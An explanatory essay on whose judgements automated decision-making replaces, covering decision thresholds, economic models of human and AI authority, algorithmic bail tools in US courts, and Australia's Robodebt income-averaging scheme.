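# Whose judgements automated decision-making replaces, and for what purpose

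## What is handed over when a decision is automated

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that people would otherwise make case by case, such as whether a defendant is released before trial, whether a patient gets another month of a medicine, or whether an applicant gets an interview. Some systems apply a short list of fixed rules. Others use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. An automated decision takes effect without a person deciding that case, whereas in decision support a person receives a score or a recommendation and then decides.

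When a decision is automated, a person no longer judges each case on its merits. Somebody still has to decide how bad each outcome would be and how much risk of it to accept, but they do so in advance, for every case at once. Often this is a different person from the one who used to decide the cases.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose an officer has to decide, after heavy rain, whether to close a public beach. She gathers facts, such as rainfall readings and water samples, and uses them to predict the chance that the water is contaminated. She values the outcomes by weighing sick swimmers against an empty beach on a warm Saturday. This sets her decision threshold, the chance of contamination above which she will close the beach. Then she acts, putting up a closure sign if the predicted chance is above the threshold. Afterwards she answers for the result to the parents of a sick child or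 the owner of a beach café.

Suppose the officer assigns a loss of 100 to leaving the beach open when the water is contaminated, 20 to closing it whatever the state of the water, and 0 to leaving it open when the water is clean. If the chance of contamination is *p*, the expected loss from staying open is 100*p*, so she should close the beach when 100*p* is greater than 20, or when *p* is above 0.2. A colleague who assigns a loss of 40 to leaving a contaminated beach open should close it only when *p* is above 0.5. If the forecast is 0.3, the officer compares an expected loss of 30 with 20 and closes the beach, while her colleague compares 12 with 20 and leaves it open. They have the same facts and the same forecast but decide differently because they assign different losses, so whoever sets the losses determines the decision.

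A threshold also implies how large the harm is relative to the cost of closing. A programmer who sets it at 0.5 because that looks neutral has put the harm at exactly twice the cost, even if he never thought about sick swimmers. The disagreement between the officer and her colleague is easy to miss because it affects only forecasts between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.05 or 0.9, they make the same decision.

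Engineers have usually divided decisions differently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes a widely used scheme of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scheme has no separate place for valuing outcomes or answering for them, the two parts that people at the beach would argue about.

### Where support turns into automation

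An older scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The boundary between support and automation falls between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the decision goes ahead if the person does nothing. Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. He points to surgical robots, which are highly automated and give the surgeon finer control of the incision.

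The control a person has on paper is a poor guide to how much she uses. The 2025 paper *When Thinking Pays Off* models a person who can either accept a system's advice or make the effort to work the case out herself. If she would be right 90% of the time and the system 85%, she would be more accurate if she ignored the advice, but the extra five percentage points may not be worth ten minutes' work on each case. It can then be rational for her to accept the advice.

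Limited attention has a similar effect. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) consider a person responsible for many kinds of decision. The more of them she watches, the worse her judgement gets. She does best to watch those where judgement matters most and leave the rest to the machine's prediction, including some she would have decided better herself. An officer with forty beaches might closely watch only the five busiest. She keeps formal authority over all forty, but what the economists call real authority over the other thirty-five has passed to the forecast.

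People do not always defer to machines, though. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information. They also made less effort when the prediction was confident. A person who works with an automated system may therefore contribute too little or override the system too often, and an organisation has to measure which is happening.

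### Prediction and payoff judgement

The beach example assumed that the officer already knew her costs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, drop that assumption. They use "judgment" to mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth, called payoff judgement here to distinguish it from the everyday sense. In their example, a bank refuses a card transaction if it is certain that the transaction is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief, and an estimate of the probability of fraud doesn't include that information.

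In the model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always yields *S*, and a risky action, which yields either a high amount *R* or a low amount *r*, with *S* in between. Closing the beach corresponds to the safe action. The world can be in one of two states, and a prediction reveals which. Payoff judgement reveals whether the risky action yields *R* or *r* in a given state, but it takes time, and the delay makes the payoff worth less.

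In a numerical example of the interaction, the safe action yields 60 and the risky action yields either 100 or 0. The two states are equally likely, and in each state there is an even chance that the risky action is the better one.

- With neither prediction nor judgement, the risky action averages 50, so the decision-maker plays safe and gets 60.
- With perfect prediction alone she still gets 60. She knows the state, but not what the risky action is worth in it.
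- With instant, free judgement alone she takes the risk only if it pays in both states, which happens one time in four. Her average is 70.
- With both, she takes the risk whenever it pays in the state that has actually arisen, half the time, and averages 80.

Judgement usually takes time and effort, and how much it takes determines whether better prediction makes it more valuable. Suppose the delay from thinking leaves her with only a fraction of the payoff. If that fraction is below 0.75, thinking is not worth the wait even with a perfect forecast. Between 0.75 and about 0.94, prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that improving one raises the value of the other, because a forecast lets her think only about the state that will arise. Above about 0.94, the delay reduces the payoff so little that, without a forecast, she would be willing to think through both states. Better judgement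 then helps her more without a forecast than with one, so the two become substitutes. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general pattern, but the cut-offs are specific to the payoffs in this example.

Agrawal and colleagues (2018) also distinguish judgement that finds hidden opportunities from judgement that finds hidden costs. A person without a forecast plays safe by default, so only discovering an unexpected benefit will change her decision. Once a good forecast has made the risky action the usual choice, only discovering an unexpected cost will change it. For example, if an officer has a reliable forecast of clean water, her judgement is useful when she notices that the only lifeguard is ill.

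Prediction allows a decision to be automated when someone can work out the payoffs in advance and program them into the machine. On this account, self-driving vehicles became possible because it is fairly easy to state what a car should do in each situation once the software can identify the situation. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines would take the common cases, where everyone knows the right action, and the cases that no forecast can tell apart, where a machine can apply a default as well as a person can. People would keep the cases in between, which a forecast can identify but which come up too rarely for anyone to have decided in advance what to do. This contradicts the common belief that people will keep the most complex decisions.

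The boundary between what people decide and what machines decide can move, because each time a person overrides the machine, the override becomes data from which the machine may learn when to expect a hidden cost. Agrawal and colleagues name rare events, privacy and workers' unwillingness to train their replacement as obstacles to this learning. In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) argue that automation may even become less likely as tools improve, because it fixes the judgement in advance and so gives up the judgement a person could exercise at the time, which better tools make more valuable. That argument is weaker than it would have been in 2019. The earlier model assumed that only people can exercise judgement, but in the 2025 paper they acknowledge that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, supplies some of it.

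### Who should hold the decision

The officer closes the beach on behalf of the town. Economists call the town the principal, meaning the person or body whose decision it ultimately is, and they call whoever decides on its behalf the delegate. The delegate could be the officer or a piece of software. The natural rule would be to choose whichever is more accurate.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows why that rule can fail. In its model, a person and an AI system each try to find out which of several options is best. The system succeeds with a fixed probability and always picks what the principal would want. The person succeeds with a probability that depends on her effort, which she dislikes, and she picks the option she prefers, which is good for the principal but not the best. Whichever lacks authority can still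 pass on what it has found. If neither finds anything, nothing happens and the payoff is zero.

When the system has authority, the person's work matters only when the system fails. If she has authority instead, her work also lets her replace the system's choice with one she prefers, so she tries at least as hard as she would without it. In both arrangements, she tries less as the system improves.

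The table shows an example of this, using the effort cost from Athey and colleagues (half the square of effort). Effort is the probability that the person finds out what the options are worth. In this example, the best option is worth 100 to the principal and the person's favourite is worth 90. The person gets half as much from the principal's best option as from her own favourite.

| How often the system succeeds | Effort if the person decides | Principal's payoff | Effort if the system decides | Principal's payoff |
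|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no system) | 1.00 | 90 | – | – |
| 50% | 0.75 | 80 | 0.50 | 72.5 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 92.4 | 0.05 | 95.2 |

If the system succeeds half the time, the principal does better to leave the person in charge, and better still to switch the system off. At 95%, the principal should hand the decision over to the system, even though the person has almost stopped paying attention. The example assumes that the person never fails when she works alone, but the general result does not depend on this. An organisation can gain by choosing a less reliable AI than it could have had if the person's interests are close enough to the principal's and her effort falls steeply as the system improves. A better system is always worth having if her interests are far from the principal's or her effort hardly responds.

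Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, which an organisation deliberately biases towards options that the person dislikes, so that she works to avoid them. But the extra effort may not lead to a better decision. In an account for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) reports Athey's example of a hiring manager who prefers people like himself. With an unbiased system, he might read every application, but he would do so to argue for the candidate who resembles him. If the organisation lets the system overrule him, he stops trying.

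Some experimental evidence supports the claim about effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and were less accurate than those with the worse AI, an effect that came mainly from experienced recruiters. The task was narrow, since recruiters judged candidates only on mathematical ability, for which Dell’Acqua had test scores. The recruiters also kept the final decision, so the experiment does not settle who should have authority.

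An organisation might instead try to pay people to make the effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that this becomes extremely expensive if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answer. Suppose a system errs once in a thousand cases. Even a perfect checker raises accuracy by only one case in a thousand, so if checking costs her one dollar of effort per case, the bonus for a correct answer has to be at least 1,000 dollars, and she would collect it nearly every time. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for deciding independently. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* finds that the best policy in its fact-checking task is to automate the cases in which the AI is confident, which people were not checking carefully anyway.

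Effort is one reason to leave a decision with the person on the spot. Another is that she knows things nobody has written down. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI will change who should make decisions as it codifies such local knowledge. All these models are about what serves the principal. They leave out the person the decision is about, who has no say in the payoffs and no one to complain to.

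For any automated decision, we can therefore ask whose decision it was, whose choices the system now carries out, and what the automation is for. At the beach, the officer decided on the town's behalf, and she may have been deciding more than her job description mentioned. Someone chose 100 or 40, and someone chose which outcomes the system counts. Economists use the term "omitted payoffs" for outcomes that matter to the decision-maker but that the system ignores. A town could use the same forecast to reduce illness among swimmers, cut its payroll, or give the officer time to find the source of the sewage. The last of these is augmentation, the use of AI to let people do more or better work.

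## Bail in the United States: the judge's prediction of risk

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The hearing normally takes place within 24 to 48 hours. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, require money bail (a deposit that the defendant forfeits by not returning), or order detention. The court decides guilt and punishment later. In most states the judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a crime. New York, where the best-known study took place, told its judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date.

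A judge decides bail in minutes, but the defendant can spend months in jail as a result. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) put the average jail stay in New York City at about two months. They also cite evidence that detention makes defendants more likely to be found guilty and less likely to be employed later.

Bail suits a comparison of human and machine prediction because the judge's decision depends on a forecast of what the defendant will do if released. Nobody needs to estimate the effect of detention, since a defendant in jail cannot skip court. Courts hold records on hundreds of thousands of past cases, and the law limits what the judge may consider besides this risk. The legislature decides which harm counts, and the judge predicts how likely it is and decides how much risk justifies detention. Sentencing also involves prediction,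 but it depends on remorse, deterrence and retribution too, which the data do not measure. If greater accuracy alone can ever justify replacing a person's judgement, it should do so for bail.

### The case for statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a trained person judges a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the recorded facts. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites his work as the start of decades of research in which statistical models predicted more accurately than people, on average, across a range of tasks.

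Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call predicting risk intrinsically hard even for experienced bail judges, because people reason poorly about probabilities. In a study outside bail in the late 1970s, a researcher asked judges in Essex County, New Jersey, to predict which of 960 defendants would reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the correlation between those predictions and what had happened 20 years later was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Judges are also less consistent than a formula, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In Louisiana, for example, sentences were about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

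Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 New York City defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whose cases reached a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges had at least this information, as well as a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist from a local non-profit organisation. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small trees of yes-or-no questions, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tested its predictions on 110,938 cases that they had kept out of the training.

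The algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5% of this group. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, roughly as the algorithm predicted, and police arrested 62.7% for a new offence.

To estimate what better forecasts could achieve, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy of releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. At the judges' own release rate, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. With missed court dates held constant, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4% to 15.4%, a cut of about 42%. Kleinberg and colleagues call missed court dates "crime" in these New York results. The gains were smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the measure of crime included new arrests. There, the policy reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or the share of defendants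 in jail by 24.5% at the same crime rate.

A further test suggests that inconsistency caused some of the judges' errors. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the same facts about each defendant. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. This algorithm could reproduce only what judges usually did with a given kind of case, so when a judge departed from the usual pattern, because of her mood, the defendant's appearance or something else outside the data, the departure tended to make the outcome worse.

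Kleinberg and colleagues simulated these gains by assuming that judges would follow the algorithm's ranking in every case. They present the gains as a measure of the possible benefit, and expect that in practice the algorithm would advise judges, who would still make the decisions.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). It affects every comparison between judges and algorithms, because the judges' decisions determined which outcomes were recorded.

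Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge jails 40 of them and releases 60, of whom 12, or 20%, miss court. A researcher estimating what would have happened if she had released all 100 might assume that the other 40 would have missed court at the same rate, adding eight missed court dates. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because she noticed something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. If their true rate is 50%, releasing them would lead to 20 missed court dates, 12 more than the researcher estimated. An algorithm trained only on released defendants would make the same mistake and recommend releasing people whom the judge was right to jail.

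The outcome is unknown only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the researcher knows what the defendant did after release and can subtract it. New York defendants came before whichever judge was on duty, so lenient and strict judges heard similar mixes of cases. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, since those defendants' outcomes were on record. They simulated jailing some of them, in order of predicted risk, until the detention rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.

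The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. By jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with an increase in detention of only 2.8 points, or a 20.1% reduction with the full 6.6-point increase.

This comparison also suggests that the 48.5% can't be fully explained by judges who predict risk well but release risky defendants because they think jail does great harm. If it could, stricter judges would differ from lenient ones only in where they set the threshold, and the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges had released. Stricter judges could have made all of their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. The rest came from across the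 risk distribution, including its safest part.

The headline figures of 24.7% and 42% are less certain because they depend on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. About 58% of the reduction in missed court dates and about 44% of the reduction in jailing remained. Most of the benefit comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and it is known whether those people missed court.

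### Equal risk and different aims

The other obstacle is omitted payoffs, which are outcomes that the algorithm does not take into account. For example, two defendants, Ana and Ben, might each have a 30% chance of missing court. Ana is the only carer of two small children. The judge assigns a loss of 100 to a missed court date, 20 to jailing Ben and 40 to jailing Ana, because her children would go into care. The judge therefore jails Ben, whose risk is above his threshold of 20%, and releases Ana, whose risk is below her threshold of 40%. If the data contain only age, charge and criminal record, the two defendants look the same and the judge appears inconsistent.

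If the risks change slightly, to 35% for Ana and 25% for Ben, the judge still releases Ana and jails Ben. A ranking based on the same risk estimates the judge used would swap them, and the expected number of missed court dates would fall from 0.35 to 0.25. A researcher who counts only missed court dates would record an improvement. By the judge's own valuation, however, the swap raises the expected loss from 55 (35 for releasing Ana and 20 for jailing Ben) to 65 (40 for jailing Ana and 25 for releasing Ben).

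The law determines whether a judge may pursue that aim. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, so a legislator could object that the judge disobeyed the statute by releasing Ana, without claiming that the judge had misjudged her risk. Only a complaint that the judge cannot predict risk is an argument for better forecasts.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested for the omitted payoffs they considered most likely. Judges might worry about violence more than about missed court dates, so the researchers checked how their ranking would affect other offences. At the judges' release rate, it also reduced new arrests by 11.1%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Judges might also care about racial equity. The basic ranking, which did not use race, left the minority share of the jail population almost unchanged, at 90.1% compared with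 88.9% under the judges. The researchers also found that an adjusted ranking could reduce racial disparities along with jailing and missed court dates. These checks make it hard to explain the judges' record by a concern for violence or race, but they do not cover other concerns, such as the welfare of Ana's children.

### When the judge keeps the last word

American courts have mostly used such tools as decision support, and Ludwig and Mullainathan call the results disappointing. Some tools predicted no better than the judges they were supposed to correct. In some places, judges returned to their old patterns within a few years. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped build a tool for New York City, blame poor construction more than machine learning itself. Builders ignored the problems of selective labels and omitted payoffs, and gave too little thought to how judges would use the output.

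They also reject the idea that judges should follow the algorithm as often as possible. An algorithm draws on far more cases than any judge will hear, but a judge can know more about the case in front of her. A court therefore needs to know whether an override adds information or noise.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool added up points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

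Judges differ in strictness as well as in skill, and a stricter judge will have fewer failures among the people she releases even if she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues separate strictness from skill by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those miss court or face a new arrest. The tool would release 84% at its official cut-off, so the researchers move the cut-off until it would also release 80%. If only 15% of that group would miss court or face a new arrest, the judge's overrides have raised the failure rate by three percentage points. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but wanted a stricter policy would have jailed the people with the highest risk scores, and her failure rate would equal the tool's.

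The selective labels problem arises again here, because the tool would release some people whom the judge jailed, and their outcomes are missing. To estimate those outcomes, Angelova and colleagues look at all defendants below a given cut-off and plot each judge's release rate for them against the failure rate among those she released. They then extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone below the cut-off, as the tool would, so her failure rate is the same as the tool's. The method works because the rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, and because many judges released nearly everyone in the low-scoring groups, so the trend only has to be extended a short way.

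They found that overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10%, about six of the 62, did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random. The 90% figure is a share of judges and does not mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

The better judges had no more experience than the others, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for similar-looking defendants. The difference seems to come from how they used information that the tool left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk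 defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

On these figures, a court that automated every decision would have fewer failures overall but would lose what its best judges add. It could try to leave discretion only to those judges, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The judges in the study usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how well judges override a tool from paperwork than about how well they do so when they have time to question the defendant and listen to a lawyer.

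Angelova and colleagues considered whether the weaker judges were pursuing other aims. The city's rules forbid this, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. The same comparison would be much harder to interpret at sentencing, where the law allows several aims. Age is the clearest example, because young people reoffend more often and so tend to get higher risk scores, yet a judge may think that youth makes an offence less blameworthy. That judge can fully accept the forecast and still have a reason to give a nineteen-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites work by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac among the evidence that decision-makers may respond to an algorithm differently depending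 on a defendant's age or social position.

### What a recommendation changes

A judge may receive both a forecast of how likely something is and a recommendation about what to do. Courts usually introduce the two together, so their effects are hard to separate. Kentucky introduced them at different times, and Albright used the gap as a natural experiment, a real-world change that happens to create comparable groups.

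Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points on a checklist. They interviewed the defendant, phoned a judge, and could tell her whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

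Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. To study marginal cases, she compared defendants on either side of the boundary between risk scores of 13 and 14. Before the law, defendants just below the boundary were already more likely to get lenient bail, by 6.5 percentage points, and afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the rate of lenient bail among defendants just above the boundary, which was 16%.

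The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could previously leave out of the conversation. Some of the effect might therefore come from judges hearing a forecast they had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She concluded that they had used it in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other cases reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the source of her finding that it raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. She also checked people on minor charges with a score of zero, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without a label. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them as well.

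Albright explains the result by the blame that judges face for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake and blame her. If she jails someone who would have returned to court, nobody finds out, so the selective labels problem that makes research difficult also shields judges from blame. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature. Suppose she counts the blame for a release that goes wrong as 100 and the harm of detention as 20, so that she jails anyone whose risk is above 0.2. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 60, her threshold rises to about 0.33, and she releases more people even though her forecast of their risk hasn't changed.

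The evidence fits this explanation without proving it. Albright had no measure of blame, and judges may have respected the legislature's wishes or come to share them. Her results do rule out the possibility that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk. The effect may also fade. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an earlier study by Stevenson as an example of judges returning to their previous patterns within a few years, and Albright identifies that study as the first to examine this Kentucky law. Her own data cover only the law's first two years.

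### Who chose the outcome and the threshold

Kentucky's pretrial agency built the checklist to predict missed court dates and new arrests, and the legislature decided which scores should lead to a recommendation of release. They made these choices before any judge heard a defendant's risk described as "moderate". According to Albright, about 90% of cases fell below the legislature's cut-off of 14 points, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature thus chose a policy of releasing far more people, but the same checklist could have supported releasing about the same number or fewer.

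Elsewhere the thresholds are chosen less publicly. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that sometimes a tool's builders set them alone, sometimes government agencies do, and sometimes the two work together. State law usually guides which outcome a tool predicts, but how the builder measures that outcome also matters. A tool that predicts new arrests predicts what the police will do as well as what the defendant will do, so its scores can reflect any bias in policing. Many tools are also secret, so a defendant's lawyer cannot examine the reasoning behind a score as she could question a witness.

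The most widely used pretrial tool is probably the Public Safety Assessment from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation. It adds up weights for nine risk factors. In 2021 Ludwig and Mullainathan reported that it was used across Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah and in cities such as Chicago and Houston, places with over 66 million residents in total. They added that nobody knows exactly how common such tools are, because American courts report their use voluntarily. In April 2025 Albright wrote that people still normally make the final decision.

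A judge can make the final decision while knowing little about the choices behind the advice. In Kentucky, the officers who telephoned judges gave them a defendant's risk level but not the points. A defendant with 13 points was recommended for release and one with 14 was not, but the judge could not tell from the words "moderate" and "high" that a single point separated them.

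## Welfare debts in Australia: the caseworker's check of the facts

An official who suspects that a welfare recipient was overpaid has to find out how much the person earned in a given fortnight, whereas a bail judge has to estimate what a defendant will do. A payslip or an employer's payroll record can usually show what the person earned. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme Australians call Robodebt, the Australian government raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people without establishing their fortnightly earnings. The scheme used a fixed rule and simple division, with no machine learning.

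The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, designed and operated the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later reconstructed what both departments had done.

### From payslips to an annual figure

For years, Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office, and had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and asked the recipient to explain the difference. If that failed, the officer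 required the employer to supply more specific pay records before deciding whether to raise a debt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the process that replaced the caseworker's check. The system took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared each fortnight's share with what the person had declared. Where the share was higher, the department invited the person to show that she had not under-reported. If she didn't, it recalculated her benefit as if she had earned the average and demanded that she repay the difference. It could also add a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".

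The officer no longer had to find evidence that a debt existed. Instead, the recipient had to find evidence to disprove it. She might have done the work five years earlier, but the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

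In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and the system used the average for those who did not. Answering could have the same result, because many people logged on, saw a correct annual total and confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread the total across fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

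### Two people with the same annual income

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims a benefit for those 13 fortnights without work and truthfully declares no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight.

Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight. An income of A$500 would have reduced her benefit by A$200, half of the A$400 above the free amount. The system therefore calculates 13 debts of A$200, or A$2,600 in all, and the penalty brings the total to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

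Her neighbour earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. He claimed the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and also declared no income, so he did receive A$2,600 too much. His annual total is A$13,000, the same as hers, so no analysis of that total could tell them apart, although their payslips would immediately show the difference.

If the employer had reported that the woman worked only in the first half of the year, the system could have avoided the error in her case by assigning all the income to that period. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period of employment, and even exact dates would not help someone who worked irregular shifts between them. In The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission explains that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. That is unlikely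 for people outside standard full-time work, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The law used actual fortnightly income so that the benefit would support people in the fortnights when they had little or no money. A rule that counted income from higher-earning fortnights in these ones defeated that purpose.

### Where the savings were to come from

The government that took office in 2013 made debt reduction a priority. In January 2015 its new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The 2015–16 Budget included a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. According to the evidence before the Royal Commission, welfare fraud was minuscule.

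The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to check them. The forecast savings therefore depended on skipping the officers' checks, and the department aimed to have as little human involvement on its side as possible, preferably none.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison approved further work on 20 February, including work on that change. By 3 March, a draft Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the version sent to a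 Cabinet committee did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March. If the proposal had been honest, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had already received their benefits.

Some officials objected. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, names Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, who was concerned in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced, and some had left the service. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. Less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human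 Services, dictated comments for the journalist that did not address the incorrect debts. In extracts reproduced by Self Employed Australia, the worker also alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already provided.

### How the scheme ended

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first gave him a new legal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but the opinion cited no statute or case. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials supplied it and said Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers used his report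 to answer their critics.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, were meanwhile cancelling debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but did not appeal on the point of law, and it went on averaging. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging. Nobody had the firm finalise the draft, and nobody acted on it.

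In 2019, two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. In November, the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

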